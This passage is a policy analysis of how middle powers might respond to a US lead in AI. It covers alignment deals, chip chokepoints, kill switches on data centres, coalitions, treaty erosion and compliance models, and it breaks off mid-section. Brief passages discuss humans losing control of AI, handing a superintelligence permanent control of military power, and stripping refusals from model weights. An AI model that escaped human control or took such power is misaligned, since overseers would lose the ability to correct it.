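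The UAE first had to loosen its ties with China. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than twice its annual economic output. That May the two governments announced the five-gigawatt data centre complex in Abu Dhabi, and a preliminary agreement reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The licence G42 received in November 2025 covered only the equivalent of up to 35,000.

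These concessions did not exempt the UAE from the June 2026 cut-off, and hosting American data centres exposed it to Iranian drones. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, adds that alignment ties a country's armed forces to its patron's priorities. During the war with Iran, the American satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of the conflict zone at the White House's request and released them only case by case, so a Gulf government that relied on them would have needed permission to see images of a nearby war.

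A long friendship with the United States does not guarantee good terms either. According to ECFR, the United States has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain. Britain could not offer as much investment as the United Arab Emirates, and most countries have even less to bargain with.

### Supply-chain leverage

A state that controls a chokepoint can hope for better terms because the leader in AI knows what that state could withhold. The Netherlands should be a strong case because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the most advanced chips. ASML also makes most DUV immersion machines, an older type that can still print fairly advanced chips.

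In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested this leverage by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about the 2022 to 2024 talks, in which the United States wanted the Dutch to stop selling DUV immersion machines to China. The Dutch appeared to do well. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales to China, which an American official called a "down payment" on Dutch cooperation. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, but the Dutch did not impose controls until June, and then issued licences that let ASML continue shipping for months. China's share of ASML's DUV immersion sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023.

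According to the interviews, however, the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked the licences soon after Washington learned of them. The United States could also have imposed its own rules on ASML's machines from the start, because they contain American technology. Former officials said the Biden administration held back mainly because it valued its alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

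ASML, a Dutch company, makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, so the Dutch government could ruin the company by withholding the machines. Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the leader cannot easily replace what it supplies and would suffer more from a break than the middle power would. The middle power must also be able to withstand retaliation in other fields, such as finance or defence.

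The test was narrow, because Washington was asking for help against China and the Dutch never threatened to withhold anything from the United States. American officials might take the danger more seriously if an ally made such a threat. China, which meets the three conditions much better, got results. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some carmakers soon ran short. That summer Washington lifted restrictions on chip-design software as part of a truce.

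Taiwan and South Korea have stronger positions in manufacturing than the Netherlands but are more exposed to retaliation. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Both rely on the United States for defence. Their leverage may also decline. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, and AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) predicts that superpowers will be able to build domestic supply chains within a few years.

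A state could also use a chokepoint to slow AI development instead of bargaining for access. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht suggests that restricting exports of ASML's machines might be against Dutch and European economic interests but still appeal as a "desperation move". The leader would have even more reason to retaliate against such restrictions than against a demand for access.

### Access agreements and a switch for American data centres

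A government can also try to make a cut-off expensive for the companies that sell AI. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that allies keep supplying the United States with chips and get frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, and that their armed forces get comparable access. Allies could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest in AI companies and use so much AI that those companies could not afford to lose them as customers.

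This would give AI companies a reason to lobby for their foreign customers, but it would not bind the American government. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it. A company could still withdraw its model from a data centre on allied soil, leaving the host with only the buildings and chips.

Another problem is what states must give in return for access. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, criticises writers who imply that Europe should offer almost anything, including energy and permitting incentives for American cloud companies. A government that publicly accepts this view weakens its own negotiators, because the seller then knows the government will not walk away.

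Forethought argues that allies need an alternative to the United States, and that China is the only one. They would have to be willing to sell China chips and chipmaking equipment if the United States refused them access. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. The threat is also least believable from the countries with the most to withhold. Taiwan can hardly threaten to supply the state that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea rely on American forces partly because of China.

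Even a good access agreement has a commitment problem. The United States might keep its promise while it needs allied chips and break it once its AI has made it strong enough to do without them. Forethought therefore suggests that allies should demand kill switches on American data centres, an idea it credits to the AI Futures Project. The allies could then destroy the data centres if Washington withdrew access.

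The switch would help only if the United States agreed to install it, could not disable it and believed that its allies would use it, and all three are doubtful. Washington would have to give foreigners the power to cripple its economy and perhaps its armed forces. According to the essay, allies would probably demand the switch only once the strategic importance of AI was obvious, and by then the United States might need them less. The United States could also keep copies of its models elsewhere or build a secret data centre without a switch. Allies that used the switch would destroy the systems they wanted access to and invite American retaliation. A false alarm or a hacker could also trigger it, and China would have strong reasons to attempt such a hack.

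As a fallback, the essay suggests that the United States could build a superintelligence that refuses to help it attack or dominate middle powers. To make this binding, Americans would have to give AI permanent control over military and political power, which the essay concedes might seem "insane" to them.

### Coalitions of middle powers

At Davos in January 2026, Mark Carney urged middle powers "to build our strength at home and to act together" (quoted in Santoro, *The Strategic Awakening of Middle Powers*, 2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can together preserve a real choice between the United States and China, though none can match either alone. Besides building frontier models together, they could negotiate access as a group and coordinate how they use their chokepoints.

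Coordinating with other suppliers could fix some of the weaknesses in the Dutch position. The United States might be able to bear the losses from replacing one supplier or punishing one small country. It would be much harder to replace Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals, Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory at the same time.

But each member would be tempted to make its own deal, and Washington could offer the first defector better access than the coalition could. The members also fear different countries. Japan worries most about China, Poland about Russia and Canada about American pressure. In *Can Middle Powers Gel?*, Shidore (2026) sees several barriers to such a coalition. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that AI will make this worse.

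So far middle powers have found it easier to agree on statements and limited projects. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* describes a new database of agreements through which they cooperate without the great powers. In autumn 2026, Norway and Finland led 20 countries and the EU in a joint call for controls on frontier AI. Chatham House points out that the signatories included non-democracies such as Singapore and the UAE. Signing such a statement is far easier than withholding exports, so the joint call is weak evidence that the group would stay united under pressure.

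### Ties with both sides

Kazakhstan has tried to work with both the United States and China on AI. In June 2026 its AI minister visited Washington to join Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to make the country a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity to offer, and it has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia while attracting Chinese investment, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*.

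Indonesia has joined the Chinese organisation and says it should be able to belong to both groups. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain has a platform built on an open Chinese model, while the kingdom buys advanced chips from Nvidia. Even Japan, a close American ally, may use cheaper Chinese models for less sensitive work. Hedging like this protects a country if it loses either supplier and gives it leverage in bargaining with both.

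Hedging works only while both powers allow it. The US State Department has warned that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in rival initiatives. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* expects that a great power that regards AI as a decisive military resource will try hard to keep its systems from spreading to third countries. A power that mainly wants customers has more reason to tolerate states that also deal with its rival. A hedging state may therefore have to choose a side just as access to AI becomes most valuable.

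### Four possible worlds

Which of these strategies works best depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at Carnegie describe four worlds that differ in the speed of progress and the size of the gap they call the frontier premium. They define Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap. The positions of the other three worlds in the table, and the strategies beside them, are inferred from the two variables.

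| World | Progress | Gap | Strategy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold a position in the supply chain that makes a cut-off costly |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adopt cheap or open models quickly and reorganise the economy around them |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate a place among the countries with the best access, through alignment or a coalition |
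| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Use AI better than others do, and keep ties with several suppliers |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, vast computing power produces large gains, American companies learn to prevent distillation, and export controls hold China back. When the US government rations its best systems, allied government agencies might keep some access, but the public would lose most of it. The speed of progress and the size of the gap are linked, because training that needs huge amounts of computing power may increase both.

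The Carnegie paper argues that leverage over the supply chain is valuable in almost every future and most valuable in the dangerous ones. The Dutch case suggests that this advice is hard to follow, and following it may also take too long. The paper cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a success, but TSMC, founded in 1987, needed about three decades to overtake Intel in manufacturing. A country that starts looking for a chokepoint now would probably be too late if change comes quickly, unless, like Japan or Germany, it already has an industry to build on.

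### The Vassal's Wager

AI Scenarios describes a much bleaker future if no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development. In its model, once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, the country with the best AI researcher improves fastest in everything that matters strategically. The superpowers then race for an overwhelming advantage. The race ends with one of them winning permanently, a trailing power attacking to prevent this, or people losing control of the AI.

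Middle powers cannot win the AI race or stop it. Those with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the paper argues that such threats are too vague, and too hard to escalate gradually, to deter reliably. Their remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with one superpower and hoping it wins. For this to work, the superpower must also avoid a major war, keep control of its AI, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to.

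Suppose the patron has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each of the other three steps, given the ones before it, has an 80 per cent chance. The wager then succeeds about 31 per cent of the time. A neutral country would face the same risks of war and loss of control, so these low odds don't by themselves make joining a side a bad choice. The choice depends on whether joining would make the eventual winner treat a middle power better or worse than staying out would.

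The model's premise, that a lead in AI decides everything else, is doubtful. The United States was the only nuclear-armed state when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, yet it could not dictate terms and instead supplied the city by air. AI might be able to improve itself, which nuclear weapons could not, but a leader in AI would still need factories, trained forces and some way to counter its rivals' nuclear weapons.

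Access to AI may also spread. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, argues that open models give other countries AI good enough for their strategic needs, at least "for now". Forethought accepts that superintelligence could leave the United States dominant. But it sees a chance that much of the gain will go to the owners of factories, skills and brands in other countries, which would still leave middle powers with something to trade.

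The wager therefore reasonably describes one extreme case, in which automated research is fast and its results quickly become usable power. AI Scenarios offers no detailed forecast for progress levelling off earlier, but it still expects middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage in that case if foreign companies automate large parts of their economies. Governments might act on the extreme case even if it is wrong. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that some governments will treat AI as a winner-take-all contest because they fear complete subordination.

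### When a state would stop bargaining

Losing access to AI would rarely be enough to make a state seek new weapons. The state would also have to face a serious threat and have no reliable ally, as with nuclear weapons in the past. A hostile neighbour with much better AI is more likely to create these conditions than a distant ally that rations its models.

The state would also need to believe that further bargaining would achieve little. It could come to believe this if the AI leader repeatedly broke its promises or learned to produce what the state had been withholding. A government that sees its leverage disappearing has a reason to start arming early, while retaliating would still hurt the AI leader. It must also be able to pay for the weapons and survive the years before they are ready, and its own leaders must agree on the danger.

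The change can be gradual. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* describes European countries investing in their own arms industries to reduce American leverage over their military decisions. They remain American allies, and their new factories may help them bargain. A nuclear programme would be a much sharper break, because they could lose the protection and trade that bargaining is meant to preserve.

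South Korea, where most people already favour having nuclear weapons, is one of the countries most likely to face this choice. It still has American protection and a memory-chip industry that American AI companies need. If the United States withdrew its troops and began making enough memory chips at home, South Korea would lose two of its best reasons to keep bargaining.

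## How these responses weaken international rules

Some ways of resisting another state's lead in AI would conflict with existing agreements. If South Korea stopped bargaining and built a nuclear weapon, it would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty or break it in secret. Bombing a foreign data centre in peacetime would violate the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and building a chemical arsenal would violate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members. Few binding international rules cover AI itself, so the main danger there is that countries that distrust the leading AI power will refuse to agree to new ones.

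### Five ways rules weaken

A weaker state may refuse to give up its own weapons until a stronger rival disarms. At a conference in Paris in January 1989, Arab governments objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. Several, including Egypt, Syria and Libya, stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention when it opened for signature in 1993. Their relative weakness explains much of this, since Israel was the only nuclear-armed country in the region and had beaten its neighbours in several wars. But Egypt had used poison gas in Yemen in the 1960s, probably before Israel had a bomb, so its chemical weapons did not begin as a response to Israel's nuclear ones. Israel also gave up nothing, yet Libya joined the convention in 2004, Iraq in 2009 and Syria in 2013, which left Egypt as the only Arab state outside it. Israel has signed the convention but never ratified it.

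A state may also leave a treaty because it fears a neighbour. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave six months' notice that they were leaving the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. The main cause was their relative weakness. They expect a Russian army to outnumber them, and mines are a cheap way to slow an invader. Norway also borders Russia but kept the ban. If an AI treaty had the same exit clause, a departing state might be able to prepare a new model within six months, before the others agreed on a response.

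Secret violation does more harm than open withdrawal in one respect, because the other members keep complying. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then expanded the programme it had promised to end. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Weakness played some part in the decision to cheat, since Soviet scientists had warned their leaders that the country was falling behind the West in molecular biology. Many officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating, although the United States had ended its programme in 1969. But a superpower with thousands of nuclear warheads did not need biological weapons to survive, and the low risk of getting caught probably mattered as much as the fear of falling behind.

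States with too little influence in one institution may found another. In 2010 China had the world's second-largest economy but less than four per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund. Member governments agreed that year to increase its share, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. By then China had founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Britain and Germany joined despite American objections. China was gaining power outside the IMF, so its example fits a rising power better than a declining one. The new bank did little damage to international rules, because it often finances projects jointly with the World Bank. China's World AI Cooperation Organisation is too new to judge, but if it and the American-led Pax Silica wrote incompatible rules, developers could choose whichever rules were easier to meet.

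Shipping is an example of countries attracting business by regulating it lightly. In 1922 an American company moved two liners to Panama's flag so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened its own registry in the late 1940s with the help of Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state. Today Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. The fees appealed to these governments because their countries were poor, but the demand came from shipowners in rich countries who wanted lower taxes, cheaper crews and fewer rules. Countries on the main trade routes later regained some control by inspecting foreign ships in port.

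If the leading powers limited what AI developers could train at home, a poor country with spare electricity could make the developers a similar offer. The countries that supply chips could respond by withholding them, much as ports can detain a ship, but they would have less control over researchers. An agreement that restricted AI research might require inspectors to interview researchers regularly. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that this would fail if the researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate.

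### Why wide participation matters

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. His paper considers an agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Each country could also check that its rivals were complying.

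A single violation could defeat such an agreement. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the model can then run on a cluster of only a few. Nobody has found a way to prove that every copy has been deleted. A country that trained and published a dangerous model would put it within everyone else's reach, whereas secretly building ten warheads above a treaty limit would not give anyone else warheads.

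The chance of such a violation therefore depends heavily on how many states could commit one. If each of n capable states complies with probability p, and they decide independently, all of them comply with probability pⁿ.

| Capable states (n) | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
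| 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

If each capable state independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying with an agreement, there is an 86 per cent chance that all of them comply when there are three, but only a 60 per cent chance when there are ten. For ten states to do as well as three, each would need about a 98.5 per cent chance of complying, which means cutting its chance of cheating by more than two-thirds.

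States' decisions about whether to follow international rules are linked. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that states seldom limit their own capabilities without some guarantee that their adversaries will too. One discovered violation can therefore lead to others. A war or a sudden technical breakthrough can also tempt many governments to break the rules at once, while a strong enforcer can keep them all compliant.

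If ten states each comply with an agreement independently with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them comply is about 60 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a shock that alarms them all, and each state complies with probability 0.99 without the shock and 0.59 with it. Each state's overall probability of complying is still 0.95 (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59). In this case, the chance that all ten comply rises to about 81 per cent, but the chance that three or more break the agreement also rises, from about one per cent to more than eight.

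When states react to the same events, an agreement is less likely to fail, but more states abandon it if it does. The NPT has survived one violator, North Korea, but might not survive several at once, so a shock that affects many states is more dangerous to it than isolated violations. An agreement on AI might fail after one violation, and further violations would then hardly matter.

Few states can currently build advanced AI. Barnett thinks the United States and China could plausibly reach an agreement and each bring in its allies. Several responses to an AI lead would make this harder. National AI programmes spread chips to more countries, and smuggled chips often leave no records that inspectors could follow. A government that expected a ban might stockpile chips. Countries that keep ties with both superpowers would be less likely to follow either into an agreement.

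Technical progress also increases the number of capable states. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would therefore need about 3,700 in three years at the low end of that range, and less than one at the high end. The range is so wide that nobody can say how long the present concentration will last.

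### The restriction loop

Barnett recommends that governments keep the chip supply chain concentrated, allow exports of chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept future inspections, and steer small buyers towards renting chips through the cloud. These measures would make a later agreement easier to enforce, but they would leave small buyers dependent on a foreign supplier that could cut them off. When the leading state restricts access, other states evade the restrictions or arm themselves, and the leading state then treats this as a reason to tighten the restrictions.

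American controls on AI chips have followed this pattern. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the best chips to China. Nvidia then made slightly weaker chips that complied with the rules, and Washington banned those a year later. Smuggling through other countries grew. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world, partly to prevent this smuggling. The cap would have applied even to Poland, a NATO member that had not been accused of smuggling. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip in return for a share of the revenue. The pattern can therefore stop, in this case partly because the restrictions hurt American companies.

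The history of nuclear trade shows how evasion and exemptions can weaken international rules. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. Pakistan evaded these by buying parts through front companies, and the head of its enrichment programme, A. Q. Khan, later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Governments tightened their controls again after they exposed his network. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the suppliers exempted India from their main restriction, even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that had joined the treaty and accepted inspections could reasonably question what they had gained by doing so.

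Whether the loop between restriction and evasion settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each unit of restriction provokes *a* units of evasion, and each unit of evasion leads the leader to add *b* units of restriction. One initial unit of restriction then leads to *ab* more, then (*ab*)², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − *ab*) if *ab* is below 1. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8, the restrictions end up about 1.7 times as tight as they began. With both at 0.9, they end up more than five times as tight, and if *ab* reaches 1, they never stop tightening. Nobody can measure *a* and *b* for real states, but the leader has some control over both. A narrow restriction gives fewer countries a reason to evade it, and a leader that can tell smugglers from honest customers can punish evasion without also punishing the honest customers.

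Restrictions can also work, as when export controls made Libya's nuclear programme slow and expensive. The loop is more dangerous in AI because a state can download much of what it needs, and because the leading state may want more than safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers an American government project that would race ahead and take unilateral control of AI development worldwide, and lists an arms race and broken international norms among its drawbacks. Other states would have little reason to accept restrictions meant to keep them permanently behind.

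### The record of 2026

The leading military powers did more damage to international rules in 2026 than disadvantaged states did, which suggests that disadvantaged states are not the main threat to those rules.

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia weakened it in 2023 by ending inspections and exchanges of data, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), though both countries said they still kept to the limits. Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. Trump refused and called for a better treaty, as The Independent's *Trump rejects Putin’s offer to extend New START nuclear treaty* reports. Thomas DiNanno, the senior American official for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate because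 China was expanding its arsenal without limits.

China refuses three-way talks because, it says, its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Its position resembles that of the Arab states on chemical weapons, and relative weakness helps explain it. Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France. But China was not a party to New START and could not have ended it. Washington could have kept the treaty's limits for a year while it looked for something better. It would have given up little by doing so, though without inspections it would have had to rely on its own intelligence to check whether Russia was complying.

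In November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). The three leaders also pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts, which suits Putin, who faces an International Criminal Court arrest warrant. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute said that the big powers dictate and the small powers suffer.

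Under the NPT, most countries give up nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise by the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Its members met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the treaty, and for the third time in a row they could not agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under international safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no possible compromise and did not put the text forward for adoption.

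Iran is the clearest case in 2026 of a weaker state damaging an international rule. It has kept inspectors out of the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). But two nuclear-armed countries had attacked Iran while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments may conclude that membership offers little protection, and also that it is safer not to enrich uranium as far as Iran did.

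Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) blames the conference's failure on a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) doubts that removing the dispute over Iran would have been enough to secure agreement. Russia opposed paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies, and both were dropped from the final draft. The five nuclear powers worked together to remove commitments to start disarmament talks and to be more open about their arsenals. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) adds that a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START was also dropped. When Viet asked for a purely procedural agreement to improve future reviews, Russia, China and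 Iran blocked it.

Chatham House's broader explanation is that powerful states now expect to gain more from bilateral pressure than from collective rules. The five nuclear powers' behaviour in New York fits this explanation well. But the treaty is still in force, and these conferences have succeeded in worse times. In 1985 nuclear arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had recently bombed an Iraqi reactor, yet the members reached consensus because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it.

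Support for international rules on military AI has also declined. In February, 85 countries attended a summit on the responsible military use of AI in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 endorsed its non-binding principles. The United States and China did not, although the United States had endorsed a similar text in Seoul in 2024, along with about 60 other countries. Most of the governments that did not endorse the principles in Spain were neither leading AI powers nor major military powers.

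The UN General Assembly has created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue does not cover military AI and cannot make binding rules. Even so, the United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it totally rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint a scientific panel to inform the dialogue, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. China has supported UN talks on AI, which requires little of it and easily sets it apart from the United States.

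Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, ended in Geneva on 21 November. They were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. By September, 76 states had supported negotiating a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed formal negotiations, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The proposal failed, and members agreed only to develop an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

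Russia did most to obstruct the conference. Its procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The American role is less clear. Khaama Press lists the United States with Russia and Israel as opponents of the treaty plan. But diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* said that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, looked for a compromise. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred non-binding rules, while China and Iran were open to a new protocol.

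Most of the reluctant states build such weapons or expect to need them. Their positions do not follow the ranking in AI. Russia is reluctant though far behind, while China and Iran, which are also behind the United States, were more flexible. Russia also has an obvious reason to avoid new limits on drones, because it is fighting a war with them. Fear of rivals matters as well. Shoker and colleagues note that in 2021 a French defence ethics committee advised continuing research into autonomy in weapons, partly to counter enemies who might develop autonomous weapons.

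### Why weaker states often want rules

States that cannot restrain a stronger state by force gain the most from rules that restrain it. In 1958 Ireland, a small neutral country, began the UN campaign that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). At the NPT conference, a large majority stopped the United States from deleting language supporting the treaty that bans nuclear tests.

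Such support often requires little sacrifice. A country with no autonomous weapons programme gives up nothing by voting to ban the weapons, and it can change its mind when a threat appears. The landmine treaty shows both the value and the weakness of rules that smaller states write for themselves. Canada led the negotiations outside the UN's consensus system, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But the treaty did not bind Russia, and five of Russia's neighbours left once the threat from Russia became serious enough.

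A much more ambitious proposal, from the researchers who described the Vassal's Wager, is an agreement in which middle powers would try to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the agreement pursued dangerous research, members would respond together, first with tighter controls, then with sanctions and embargoes, and finally with complete economic isolation. Agreeing on these steps in advance would make the threat predictable and spread any retaliation across the whole group.

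The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population, so that the first countries to sign would not face a superpower alone. The population requirement is harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce nearly 30 per cent of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its people, so they would need India or several other large developing countries to join. The EU and India alone would just about meet both thresholds, although in June 2026 India's prime minister was asking for unrestricted access to American models.

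As the group grew, staying outside would bring greater disadvantages. The hope is that one superpower would eventually join to put pressure on the other, and that both would then have more reason to cooperate than to race. The proposal's main advantage over a plan that requires Washington and Beijing to agree first is that it could start without either's consent.

The coalition would hurt its own members first. By refusing AI services from outsiders, they would cut themselves off from frontier models, much as the American order did in June 2026. Many would also be imposing trade restrictions on the United States, the country that defends them. The United States could retaliate against these allies, which would start the restriction loop in the other direction. Each member would also be tempted to defect, as in any coalition of middle powers.

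The proposal also claims a right to use force in extreme cases, because it treats sufficiently dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments read this narrowly. If middle powers stretched it to cover research, stronger countries could use the same argument against them, and small states depend most on the ban on force.

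Timing may be the largest obstacle. According to the proposal, even complete isolation might not stop a superpower that believed it was close to total victory. Sanctions would work best well before that point, when most governments would still doubt that superintelligence was coming and see little reason to pay to prevent it.

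## Assurances, shared access and verification

A leading AI power could make other states less afraid of it by promising not to use its advantage against them, sharing the technology, or letting them check what it builds. These offers all face a commitment problem, because a state that has become much stronger can withdraw them.

### Promises not to use the advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. AI might make the country so rich and powerful that a penalty for breaking its promise, though severe by today's standards, would hardly matter. Its intentions might also change, since a new president may not share the aims of the one who made the promise, and even the same president may become more ambitious as the country's power grows.

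A government ties its hands when it makes a promise that would harm it to break. The US president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example, so that breaking the vow would damage America's reputation. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in East Asia which suggests that the risk of such damage can make assurances believable. But they doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments could punish the United States only if it still needed their cooperation.

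Sunk costs are costs that a state pays whatever it does later. A state that mobilises its army in a crisis shows how much it cares about the outcome, because mobilising is expensive. Sunk costs do not make promises of restraint credible in the same way. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would have even more reason than an honest one to keep them from attacking early, so it would pay the same costs and break its promise later.

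A foreclosure guarantee would make domination impossible, or at least very difficult. To offer one, the United States might build only AI systems that lacked the most threatening abilities, or that refused to help attack another country. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and anyone who has its weights can cheaply remove the refusals. Foreign governments would also have to believe that the United States had no secret system without these limits. Even a system that did only peaceful research might invent something with military uses, or help build a successor that would obey any order.

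Patell and Guest also suggest putting valuable assets in escrow with a third party. For example, the United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. To deter an attack, the chips would have to be worth more than the United States could gain by attacking. It might also try to seize them in the same operation.

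Less drastic steps could begin sooner. Companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could narrow the exceptions that let a president delay telling its intelligence committees about covert action. Patell and Guest think several such measures together might reassure a government unsure of American intentions, but would not convince one that already expected the worst.

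### How much reassurance is enough

In the simplest model in the paper's appendix, a worried state can either attack the leader now or wait. If it attacks, each side loses c. If it waits and the leader later exploits its advantage, the worried state loses V_B, which is larger than c. An aggressive leader would gain V_D by exploiting its advantage but would incur a penalty m for breaking its promise not to, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least V_D. For example, a penalty of 30 would not stop a leader that expected to gain 100.

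Now suppose the leader is restrained today but has a probability p of becoming aggressive before it gains the advantage. The worried state loses pV_B on average by waiting, so it holds back only if p ≤ c/V_B. This condition applies only if the penalty m is below V_D, because otherwise even an aggressive leader would keep its promise.

The same rule can apply to responses milder than war. The table sets the possible loss at 100, uses invented costs, and assumes that each response would fully protect the worried state.

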